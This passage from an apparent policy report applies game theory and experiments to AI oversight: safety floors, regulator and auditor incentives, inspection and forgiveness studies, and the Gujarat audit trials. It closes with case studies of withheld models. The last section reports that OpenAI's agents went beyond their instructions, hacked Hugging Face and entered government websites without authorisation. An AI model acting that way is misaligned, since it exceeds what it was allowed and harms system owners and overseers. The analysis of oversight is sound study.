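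Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than it reaches already. The general developer now invests nothing, because it knows the specialist will still have to bring the product up to 0.49. The general developer's payoff rises to 0.245. The specialist makes the whole investment and earns only 0.005, but this is better than walking away. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

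| Floor | General developer's investment | Safety of product | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| General developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| General developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these payoffs, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A floor just above 0.375 lowers it most, by a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the general developer would lose more revenue by cutting its investment than it would save.

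Setting floors for both companies (last row) doubles safety and leaves both better off than with no rule. They could not have reached this result by agreement alone. Once the general developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5, and the general developer would end up with 0.125. The general developer would foresee this and invest less. The floors commit both companies to their promised investments, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

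In this example, a strict floor on the specialist alone produces just as safe a product but leaves the specialist with no profit. The specialist would leave the market if its costs were any higher than the general developer expected. Keeping specialists in business is therefore part of the case for binding both companies, along with safety.

Laufer and colleagues prove two general results for this version of the game. Whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies receive some of the revenue, at least one floor on the specialist lowers safety, and at least one pair of slightly higher floors makes both companies better off. The extent of the damage depends on the game's parameters, including the revenue split. If the general developer receives 20 per cent of the revenue, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire, but if it receives 80 per cent, the range starts at about 0.30.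 The split may also change in response to the rule. In the paper's worked example, where the companies choose the split that maximises their joint payoff, the general developer takes about 88 per cent of the revenue under the 0.49 floor.

They also solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in both safety and performance, across a grid of safety floors and revenue shares. Floors backfired when they were just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist. Floors that benefited both companies bound them about equally. Further simulations varied how safety work affected the cost of performance work. When it raised that cost a lot, the companies divided the work, and a floor on the general developer led it to handle safety while the specialist handled performance. When safety work made performance cheaper and the rules bound both companies, both did more than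 the rules required.

The game assumes that everyone obeys the floor, so it leaves out inspection. It also assumes that a specialist who spends enough can make up for missing safety work. This is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, but less so for a general model that can plan cyberattacks, a danger that a specialist may be unable to correct. Laufer describes the model in Fast Company Middle East as "not a measure of any existing law". It still gives a good reason to be suspicious of any rule that sets the requirement for specialists slightly below what they already do.

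### When users and regulators copy what works

Companies and agencies may not calculate an equilibrium, but they do notice which of their peers are doing well. *Evolutionary game theory* studies what happens when strategies that earn more spread, for example because others copy them. In a very large population with two strategies, the share x that uses the first changes at the rate

x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first − payoff of the second).

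If 20 per cent of developers comply and the payoff from complying is 0.5 higher than from not complying, the share that complies rises at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 per unit of time. In smaller populations, chance also matters. In the models below, a player compares its payoff with that of a random peer and is more likely to copy the peer's strategy the higher the peer's payoff is relative to its own. At the strength of copying used in these models, a player copies a peer whose payoff is 4 higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a peer with the same payoff. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The simulations measure the share of time that the population spends in each pattern of behaviour.

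Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, apply this method to three populations. Users decide whether to trust an AI product, meaning here to adopt it. Developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or save the expense. In the simulations, adoption is worth 4 to each party if all goes well. Safe development costs 0.5, a regulator that enforces fines an unsafe developer 1.5, and imposing the fine costs the regulator another 0.5. Enforcement itself costs 0.5 in the cheaper case. An unsafe product is worth 4e to a user, where e is at most 1 and is negative if the product does net harm. When users adopt, the payoffs are:

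| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4e | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4e | 4 | 4 |

If users do not adopt, nobody earns anything, and safe development and enforcement still cost 0.5 each.

In every case, the regulator earns more by not enforcing. Lax regulators therefore spread, and developers stop working on safety. Users then adopt unsafe products if e is positive and avoid AI altogether if e is negative. Raising the fine on developers doesn't change this outcome, because regulators soon stop imposing it. The result holds whatever the figures, as long as enforcement costs the regulator something and brings it no benefit.

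One remedy is to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers. If the reward exceeds the cost of imposing the fine by 1.5 and all users adopt the product, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developing safely is the better choice for developers when more than a third of regulators enforce. As more developers become safe, fewer regulators enforce, and unsafe development then rises again. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles in some of their simulations. In others, where few users, developers and regulators cooperated at the start, users never came to trust the product. No reward of this kind can sustain full compliance, because regulators, like the overseer in the inspection game, lose their incentive to act once violations become rare.

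The second remedy is for users to adopt only when the regulator has a good record. A regulator that never enforces then earns nothing, because it loses the payoff of 4 that it receives from adoption. If it enforces, it earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 even when every developer complies. When enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly, simulations with 100 players in each population led to trust, enforcement and safe development, whatever the reward for catching violators and whether or not unsafe products did net harm.

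This remedy fails if enforcement costs more than the regulator can earn from adoption. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost from 0.5 to 5, regulators stopped enforcing in most conditions. If unsafe products did net harm, safe development and adoption never emerged. If unsafe products were still mildly useful, careful users were worse off than trusting ones would have been, because they refused products that would have benefited them. The figures 0.5 and 5 are arbitrary, but in general conditional trust can sustain full compliance only if the regulator gains more from being trusted than it spends on enforcement.

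That limit is serious for advanced AI, since evaluators compete with developers for the same staff and computing power. Alalawi and colleagues recommend public investment in evaluation and suggest that evaluators register their planned tests in advance so that outsiders can judge their work. The model makes conditional trust look easier than it is, because users learn each regulator's record without effort or expense. It also assumes that regulators' income depends on adoption. This describes private certifiers fairly well, but a government agency with a fixed budget may lose nothing when users stay away.

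### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova and colleagues (2023) studied a proposed market in which governments set safety targets and developers hire private regulators to check their compliance. They looked for a way to reward the regulators that would still work after developers began to behave safely. A *bounty* pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, whereas a *vigilant incentive* pays it unless the government discovers that it missed something it should have caught.

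The difference matters because developers can adapt to their auditor. Suppose they comply when the auditor is thorough and cut corners when it is lax, and that thoroughness costs the auditor 0.5. Under a bounty of 2, the thorough auditor catches nobody because its clients comply, so it loses 0.5. The lax auditor also catches nobody but earns 0, so auditors would learn to be lax. Under a vigilant incentive of 2, the thorough auditor earns 1.5. If the government discovers 60 per cent of the violations that the lax auditor misses, the lax one earns only 0.8.

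In this example, the government must discover at least a quarter of missed violations for thoroughness to pay. It might do so by repeating a sample of audits or by investigating incidents after release. Raising the payment from 2 to 5 would reduce the necessary share to a tenth. But the scheme relies on developers misbehaving when they can. If they all complied regardless of who audited them, lax auditors would never miss anything and would earn 0.5 more than thorough ones. The government would then need to test the auditors directly, for example by giving them models with known faults.

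### Users who can check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* treats trust as reduced checking rather than as adoption. Users deal with the same developer for ten rounds and can choose among five strategies. They can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or adopt it and check every round, then stop using it if it proves unsafe. Under the fourth strategy, users check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Under the fifth, they check only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds, in case the developer has improved.

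A safe product is worth 4 a round to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. If a check costs 1, a user who always checks a safe developer earns 3 a round, one who stops checking regularly after three safe rounds earns about 3.5, and one who never checks earns 4. An unsafe developer that pays a penalty of 0.1 earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. A safe developer earns 3.5 from either. If everyone adopts at first, about one user in nine has to check for safe development to earn the developer more than unsafe development. Checking therefore benefits all users, but each user does better if others do it.

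Three outcomes can be stable in the model. In the first, users adopt safe products, which is stable if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. In the second, users adopt unsafe products, which is stable if the penalty is too small and the products are still somewhat useful. In the third, developers remain unsafe and users adopt nothing, which is stable if unsafe products do net harm. When the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and unsafe products do net harm, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and which one occurs depends on the starting point, much as in the assurance game.

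In the simulations, developers became fully compliant when the cost of checking was low, even with a penalty of 0.1, well below the safety cost of 0.5. At a checking cost of 0.5, compliance rose and fell in cycles, and at 1 it collapsed and users abandoned the product. Full compliance at a low checking cost may not last, because users who never check always earn slightly more from a safe developer than users who check, and should slowly replace them.

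The exact breaking point depends mostly on the modelling choices. The researchers repeated the exercise with computer agents that learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. When these agents learned fast and rarely experimented, every developer became unsafe at a checking cost of 1. When they learned slowly and experimented often, 56 per cent of developers still complied at a cost of 2. An overseer therefore can't use these figures to work out how cheap audits need to be. The more reliable lesson is that making checks cheaper helps, for example by publishing audits in a standard form, and works best alongside a penalty larger than the cost of safety.

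Checking also works in the model because a user who checks learns the truth and can leave. A business can test whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but it cannot easily find out whether the developer skipped a test for dangerous biological knowledge. And if the harm falls on people who never bought the product, customers may keep buying it even after learning that it is unsafe.

### Language models as the players

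In 2025 researchers began to give the same roles to language models. In *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, Buscemi and colleagues had models including OpenAI's GPT-4o play users, developers and regulators. They compared single games with repeated ones, unconditional trust with conditional trust, and players with different assigned personalities. The language models trusted less and defected more than evolutionary game theory predicts. Rewards for regulators worked when users trusted fully. Making trust conditional could damage cooperation, although in the evolutionary model conditional trust was the remedy that worked best when enforcement was cheap. Trust also varied between language models.

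In *Media and Responsible AI Governance*, Balabanova and colleagues added journalists and commentators who could investigate developers or regulators and advise users. In both the evolutionary and the language-model versions of the model, good reporting could partly substitute for formal regulation, provided the commentators had a reason to spend resources on investigating.

These simulations are weak evidence about how companies behave. A language model that reads a description of payoffs doesn't lose money, answer to shareholders or risk prosecution. Its training data probably includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and of AI regulation, so it may be repeating what people have written about such games. Running one model a hundred times is also a poor way to learn about a hundred companies, because every run shares the same training. Findings that differ between models probably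 reflect the models themselves rather than how companies behave.

They are more useful as a test of the theory's assumptions. If players that receive the same payoffs behave differently when the wording changes, then payoffs alone don't determine behaviour, and an evolutionary model based only on payoffs may be leaving out something important. The results would also matter directly if developers or overseers began to let language models make some of these decisions.

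## Experiments with people: inspection, forgiveness and auditors' pay

Experiments with people avoid one weakness of those simulations, because the players keep the money they win. They can also directly test the inspection game's oddest prediction, that a larger penalty reduces inspections and leaves the violation rate unchanged.

### Larger penalties, fewer thefts

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for this purpose. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reported two experiments with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Each then played either a citizen or an inspector for 30 rounds, in groups of two citizens and two inspectors that changed every round. A citizen could gain 5 points by stealing from the other citizen,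 who lost 10. Each inspector watched one citizen and could spend 5 points to inspect, receiving 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief kept the 5 points but lost 6 as a penalty in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half.

In equilibrium, citizens should steal half the time under either penalty, while the inspection rate should fall from 83 to 20 per cent when the penalty rises. Inspections did fall, but by much less. Thefts also fell, and the penalty affected them more strongly than it affected inspections. The order of the penalties did not affect this pattern.

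Under the high penalty, inspectors inspected more than the predicted 20 per cent of the time, so theft lost money on average and citizens stole less than the predicted half of the time. Under the low penalty, inspectors inspected less than the predicted 83 per cent of the time, so theft was profitable and citizens stole more. Rauhut and Junker compared these patterns with simulated players who learned imperfectly or chose partly at random, and concluded that penalties deter because people's strategic reasoning is limited. The usual argument is the reverse, that penalties fail because criminals are irrational. But 15 rounds at each penalty may be too few to distinguish a lasting fall in theft from the temporary one that Tsebelis expected.

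In a later experiment with 200 subjects, Rauhut varied the inspectors' reward instead of the thieves' penalty. In theory, a larger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft without changing the inspection rate. Theft did fall, but inspections rose. Rauhut distinguishes a *strategic* effect, in which one side's incentives change the other side's behaviour, from an *own-incentive* effect, in which a side's incentives change its own behaviour. Equilibrium theory predicts only the strategic effect, but the subjects showed both. Rauhut also describes his 2009 work as confirming the theory on penalties, although Rauhut and Junker's results confirm only the fall in inspections.

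If developers and inspectors behave at all like these subjects, raising the penalty and making inspections more rewarding will each reduce violations.

### Bonuses for good behaviour

An overseer could also reward developers that it finds complying. In theory this backfires if the overseer pays the bonus itself, because inspecting a compliant developer becomes more expensive. In the earlier example, an inspection cost 1 and an undetected violation did harm of 10, so developers violated at 10 per cent of releases. If the overseer also pays a bonus of 2 whenever an inspection finds compliance, and v is the violation rate, it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when

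10v = 1 + 2(1 − v).

The violation rate therefore rises to 3/12, or 25 per cent.

In *Encouraging compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared bonuses with fines in the laboratory. Fines deterred violations, as theory predicts. Bonuses did much less harm than predicted, presumably because subjects liked receiving them and thought less about how the bonuses would affect the inspector. Fines still worked better when the rules fixed their size in advance.

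The ranking can change when the same two people interact repeatedly and the inspector decides when to reward or punish. In laboratory games of this kind between employers and workers, rewards worked better than sanctions, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. An overseer's relationship with a large developer is closer to this setting, since they meet often and the overseer can choose to relax a requirement as a reward.

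An overseer can fund rewards from fines instead of its own budget. In *A self-funding reward mechanism for tax compliance*, Fatas, Nosenzo and colleagues compared two ways of sharing out the fines collected from tax evaders. One treated people who had passed an audit the same as unaudited people, and the other favoured those who had passed. Favouring them increased compliance when tax payments also produced a benefit for society. An overseer of AI developers could use fines to refund the inspection fees of those that pass, though with so few developers there might be no fines to share in most years.

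### Forgiveness when errors are common

The repeated games in the earlier sections give an overseer several ways to respond to an apparent violation. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied which ones people choose. Their 384 subjects played at Harvard in 2009 and 2010. In each round, a player could cooperate by paying 2 units, worth about 7 cents, to give a partner a larger benefit. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, so a match lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Subjects knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

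When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32 per cent of the time. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, they cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each treatment, and simulated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies subjects used.

| Strategy | Share, ratio 1.5 | Earnings, ratio 1.5 | Share, ratio 4 | Earnings, ratio 4 |
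|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Defect for ever after one defection | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Defect once after two defections in a row | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Always cooperate | 0% | −1.3 | 6% | 28.1 |

Patience with a partner earned subjects money when cooperation was worth a lot and lost them money when it was not. At ratios of 2 and above, about 60 per cent of subjects used *lenient* strategies, which overlook a first defection. Many said they had assumed it was an error. They mostly waited to see whether the partner defected again, rather than forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat does. Their patience seems to have been calculated rather than kind, because subjects who gave more to a stranger in a separate game were no more lenient.

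A partner who forgives every isolated defection can be cheated every other round. In the treatment with a ratio of 4, opening with a defection and then playing the lenient strategy in the table would have earned 0.2 per cent more than any strategy the subjects used. At a ratio of 2, a similar strategy would have earned about 5 per cent more. The subjects, students playing for 90 minutes, never exploited this weakness, but a company's lawyers would notice if an overseer always ignored a first violation. An overseer that wants to be lenient should therefore keep a record of first violations, so that a developer cannot start afresh after each one.

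The 23 per cent who always defected at a ratio of 4 earned about 29 per cent less than the most successful group. Many of them had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. An agency that has always enforced strictly could be in the same position, since it has no record of how developers behave under flexible enforcement.

Errors did little harm to cooperation until they became frequent. With a ratio of 4, subjects cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. An overseer may therefore gain much more by halving a high rate of false alarms than by eliminating the last few.

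*It's Payback Time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, reanalyses the same data with an added strategy called Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be sustained in equilibrium. Payback accounted for most of the support previously credited to tit-for-tat, so the estimated shares depend on which strategies researchers include. The finding that people usually overlook a first defection is more reliable, because it comes directly from their moves.

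Players can also respond to intentions when they see them. In a version of the game that showed what each partner had meant to do, cooperation returned to about the level of games without errors, and most subjects ignored accidents entirely. An overseer can sometimes learn a developer's intention from a dated test plan or an internal message. These documents are weaker evidence than the experimenter's display, because a developer that expects an inspection can write them with the inspector in mind.

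### Public and private evidence

In Fudenberg's game both players saw the same moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) examined what happens when each player has separate evidence that may be wrong. Its 206 subjects in New York played matches of about ten rounds under one of three conditions. In one, players saw their partner's moves exactly. In the other two, they saw a signal of each move that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both players saw both signals under *public* monitoring, while each saw only the signal about the other under *private* monitoring.

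| | Exact | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |

Subjects cooperated as often under private monitoring as they did with exact information, even though private monitoring should make cooperation very difficult, because the partner will probably take any punishment as unprovoked. About a fifth of those with private signals seem to have kept a running tally, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperated as long as the tally was not negative. This is a sensible method for an overseer with unreliable tests, because an occasional alarm does not end cooperation with a developer that has a good record.

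Subjects were more willing to overlook a bad signal, and to resume cooperation after defecting, when the signals were public. But the 12-point gap in overall cooperation between public and private monitoring was not statistically significant. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compared the two under several sets of payoffs and found that public signals increased cooperation only when its benefits were small relative to its cost. The benefit in Aoyagi's game was 3.8 times the cost, so the two results are consistent. Publishing test evidence should therefore help most where a developer gains little from a good relationship with its overseer.

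After each match, Aoyagi's subjects saw the complete history, including their partner's real moves, and could learn how often the signals had been wrong. Overseers and developers rarely get this feedback, so an agency that wrongly accused a developer may still believe the accusation months later.

### Whether control destroys goodwill

Inspection can also offend people who would have complied anyway. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give another player, the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free to give any amount.

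When the principal required at least 10 points, agents gave up 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when the principal set no minimum. A minimum of 5 lowered the average further, from about 25 to 12, but a minimum of 20 raised it from about 17 to 25. A minimum forces the least generous agents to give more and leads some of the generous ones to give less. A very low minimum gets almost nothing extra from the first group and still annoys the second. If AI developers react to overseers in the same way, token inspections could be worse than either serious inspections or none.

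Later evidence suggests that this effect is smaller. When other researchers repeated the two milder versions four times, with 476 students in all, some agents again gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to make control harmful on balance. The original game also differed from regulation because giving was voluntary. A developer that runs a legally required test is meeting an obligation, so it has little reason to resent inspection the way an agent might resent control over a voluntary gift.

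Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) examined a similar question in a 20-week field experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After the fourth week, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $3) for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose to roughly twice their earlier level and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine in week 17. There was no such change at the other four centres.

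One plausible explanation is that parents felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine let them pay for her time. Another is that they were unsure how the centre would react to lateness, and learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. The second explanation matters more for AI rules, because companies also worry about unknown consequences. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that skipping a test will lead to a ban that would lose it $50 million. If a new law makes it clear that the only consequence is a $3 million fine, the developer's expected loss from skipping the test falls from $5 million to at most $3 million.

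The study had only six treated centres in one city and followed them for four weeks after the fine ended, so it cannot show that the damage was permanent. It also isn't evidence against large fines. A fine of $100 would probably have made most parents arrive on time, regardless of how they felt about it.

### Who pays the auditor

The most useful evidence for AI oversight comes from two large trials on industrial pollution that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required many plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The plant chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, so an auditor that reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

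The first trial, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants, usually soon after the audit, and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these *backchecks*.

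Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust), while the backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented them. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

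Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period and reported more honestly under the new system. This is strong evidence that the payment arrangements, rather than a shortage of honest people, caused the false reports. In the terms used earlier, the auditor's *type* mattered less than its incentives, so an overseer that looked for trustworthy auditors but let developers choose and pay them would probably still get false reports.

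The trial provides less evidence about which change produced the results, because almost every auditor in the new system faced both random assignment, which removes the threat of losing the client, and backchecks, which create a risk of exposure. A government that copied only the central fund might get much weaker results, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of checks can save money by not visiting the plant.

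The plants' response is as important as the auditors'. The plants spent money on cutting emissions because the regulator read the reports and could close a plant that polluted heavily. If the regulator had lacked that power, honest audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

### More inspections or better-aimed ones

The second trial, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), tested the regulator's own inspections at 960 plants. The researchers roughly doubled inspections at half of these plants for two years and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

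The additional visits failed mainly because they went to the wrong plants. The regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits found fewer of these than the visits that officials chose themselves. When officials chose, half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that these chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the direct finding that doubling inspections achieved little.

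This conflicts with the earlier case for random inspection at a published rate, because random draws ignore what the overseer already knows. An overseer could inspect every developer at random at a modest rate and add inspections where incident reports or complaints raise suspicion. The random inspections would also show whether officials' suspicions were accurate, which Gujarat's regulator could not easily have learned from the inspections it chose itself.

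### From students and factories to AI developers

None of these subjects was an AI developer. Most of the laboratory subjects played for a few dollars or euros, and they decided alone, within seconds in Fudenberg's experiment. A company's deployment decision passes through engineers, lawyers and a board. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed comparisons of groups with individuals in 2012 and concluded that groups usually behave more like the self-interested, calculating players of game theory than individuals do.

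If so, the findings on goodwill should transfer least well. A board is unlikely to cut its safety budget because it resents an inspection, although individual researchers who feel distrusted may become less willing to volunteer information. The information effect of a small fine should still apply, since it requires only that a company update its estimate of the worst consequence.

The deterrent effect of larger penalties is harder to judge. Rauhut and Junker attribute it to limited reasoning, and a committee with good lawyers may reason better than a student. But the penalty paradox also depends on the overseer quickly cutting inspections, and government agencies will probably react even more slowly than the Leipzig inspectors did. A larger penalty should therefore still reduce violations, though we can't infer by how much from the laboratory results.

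Leniency towards a first, ambiguous violation should carry over to AI oversight in minor and reversible matters, because it is worthwhile whenever errors are common and both sides value the relationship. But the exact form it took in the experiments should not carry over, because subjects had about 80 rounds to learn and knew the error rate, while an overseer may see three major releases a year from a developer and not know how often its own tests are wrong.

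The result on auditors' pay is the most likely to apply to AI oversight. The auditors and factories were real businesses, the sums affected their livelihoods, and the pressure on auditors came from being hired by the companies they audited, as AI evaluators are hired by developers. But the remedy relied on a measurement that a second team could repeat. If two teams measure dust in the same chimney and get very different results, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied, whereas two honest teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may disagree because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities. Paying evaluators for agreement would then encourage them all to use the same conventional tests. An overseer could start by applying the remedy to tests that have a fixed procedure and a numerical result, and use backchecks elsewhere mainly to find out whether the evaluator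 did the work it reported.

The value of discretion depends on what officials know. Gujarat's inspectors had visited the same plants for years and could see smoke from the road. A new AI regulator has little comparable experience, but it oversees so few developers that it can visit all of them. Its judgement will matter more in choosing which models and dangers to examine than in choosing which developers to visit.

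## When developers hold back a model, and how outsiders read it

In the experiments, players usually knew how much a player would give up by making each move. Outsiders who see a real developer hold back a model have to estimate how much the developer is giving up. The estimate matters because a delay is evidence of care only if a careless developer would have been unwilling to give up that much.

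One of the first disputes over a withheld model concerned GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a small version, citing risks of fake news, spam and impersonation, then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led the research team that built it, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches. Some researchers praised OpenAI for setting a precedent. Others accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and complained that they could not check the claim without the model. Two graduate students built their own copy by August, and when OpenAI released the full version it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not have known this in February, so the outcome doesn't prove that its caution was insincere. But OpenAI had no commercial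 product then and lost no sales by waiting, so a careless company could have held the model back just as easily.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to offer to the public. The model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Anthropic offered EU governments and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, restricted access for testing through Project Glasswing.

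Testers with access could check unusually well whether the model was dangerous, because software makers can confirm whether a reported flaw is real. But testing the model could not show them why Anthropic was holding it back. Most other people had to trust Anthropic even about the danger. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The breach suggests weak security rather than insincerity, since a developer can believe its model is dangerous and still fail to secure it.

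Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The announcement came in April, so the public could not have inferred anything from the first two months of the delay.

TPI Media Group suggested that Anthropic restricted Mythos in a way that was good for business because it inspired awe of the model. Amodei disputes that reading and lists Mythos among several decisions that he says were expensive for Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions had a substantial cost and does not think they were schemes. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

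A careless developer might also have waited four months if it lacked the chips to serve the model widely. New models go out of date quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that cared only about sales would therefore normally release a leading model at once, but it loses much less by waiting if it can serve only a small part of the demand. Suppose a lead over rivals is worth 1 a month to a company that can serve all the demand. Waiting four months loses that company 4, while a company that can serve only a quarter of the demand loses 1. If the publicity from the delay is worth 2, the second company gains by waiting even if it is careless.

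To judge between these explanations, an outsider would want records from February to June of the computing capacity Anthropic had available for customers and the state of its safeguards, with dated test results. If the safeguards improved shortly before the release and the capacity did not, caution is the better explanation. If new chips arrived in June and the safeguards were much the same as in February, the company was probably waiting for the chips.

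### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In September it disclosed more cases of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) going beyond their instructions, including entering government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

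The following week, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

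Outsiders had better evidence of the danger than of OpenAI's response. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI attributed it to its own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face could therefore confirm that OpenAI's agents were capable of serious unauthorised acts. But the public could not see GPT-6.1 Astra's test results or the standard it had failed to meet, and had only OpenAI's word that training had stopped.

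The next day the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In it, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by a model staying within its authorised scope. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

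None of the three questioned OpenAI's stated reason, but they did not think the company deserved much credit. Baronchelli's comparison explains why. If people expect every manufacturer to hold back a product that fails its own safety test, a company that does so has only met a minimum standard.

A careless developer might well have made the same decision. After a summer of publicised hacks, releasing a model that staff thought might exceed its authority would have invited lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI also had an earlier Astra model to sell in the meantime. Suppose that in these circumstances careful developers would shelve such a model 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 60 per cent. An outsider who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI was careful should then raise that estimate only to 60 per cent.

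The training pause was probably a bigger sacrifice than the shelved release, because it delayed every later model that depended on the training. It is also harder to confirm, because OpenAI could have used the idle chips to serve customers, and someone watching its data centres' electricity use might then have noticed no change.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post about the share prospectus Anthropic filed in late October, thezvi was already looking ahead to the next version, "6.2 Astra". Outsiders can use a successor to check how seriously OpenAI takes its standard. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the problem. An outsider would therefore want to see the written standard, dated before the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, along with that model's scores and its successor's on tests OpenAI had not used in training. If the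 successor passed only because OpenAI had lowered the standard, the September decision would look more like a response to bad publicity.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

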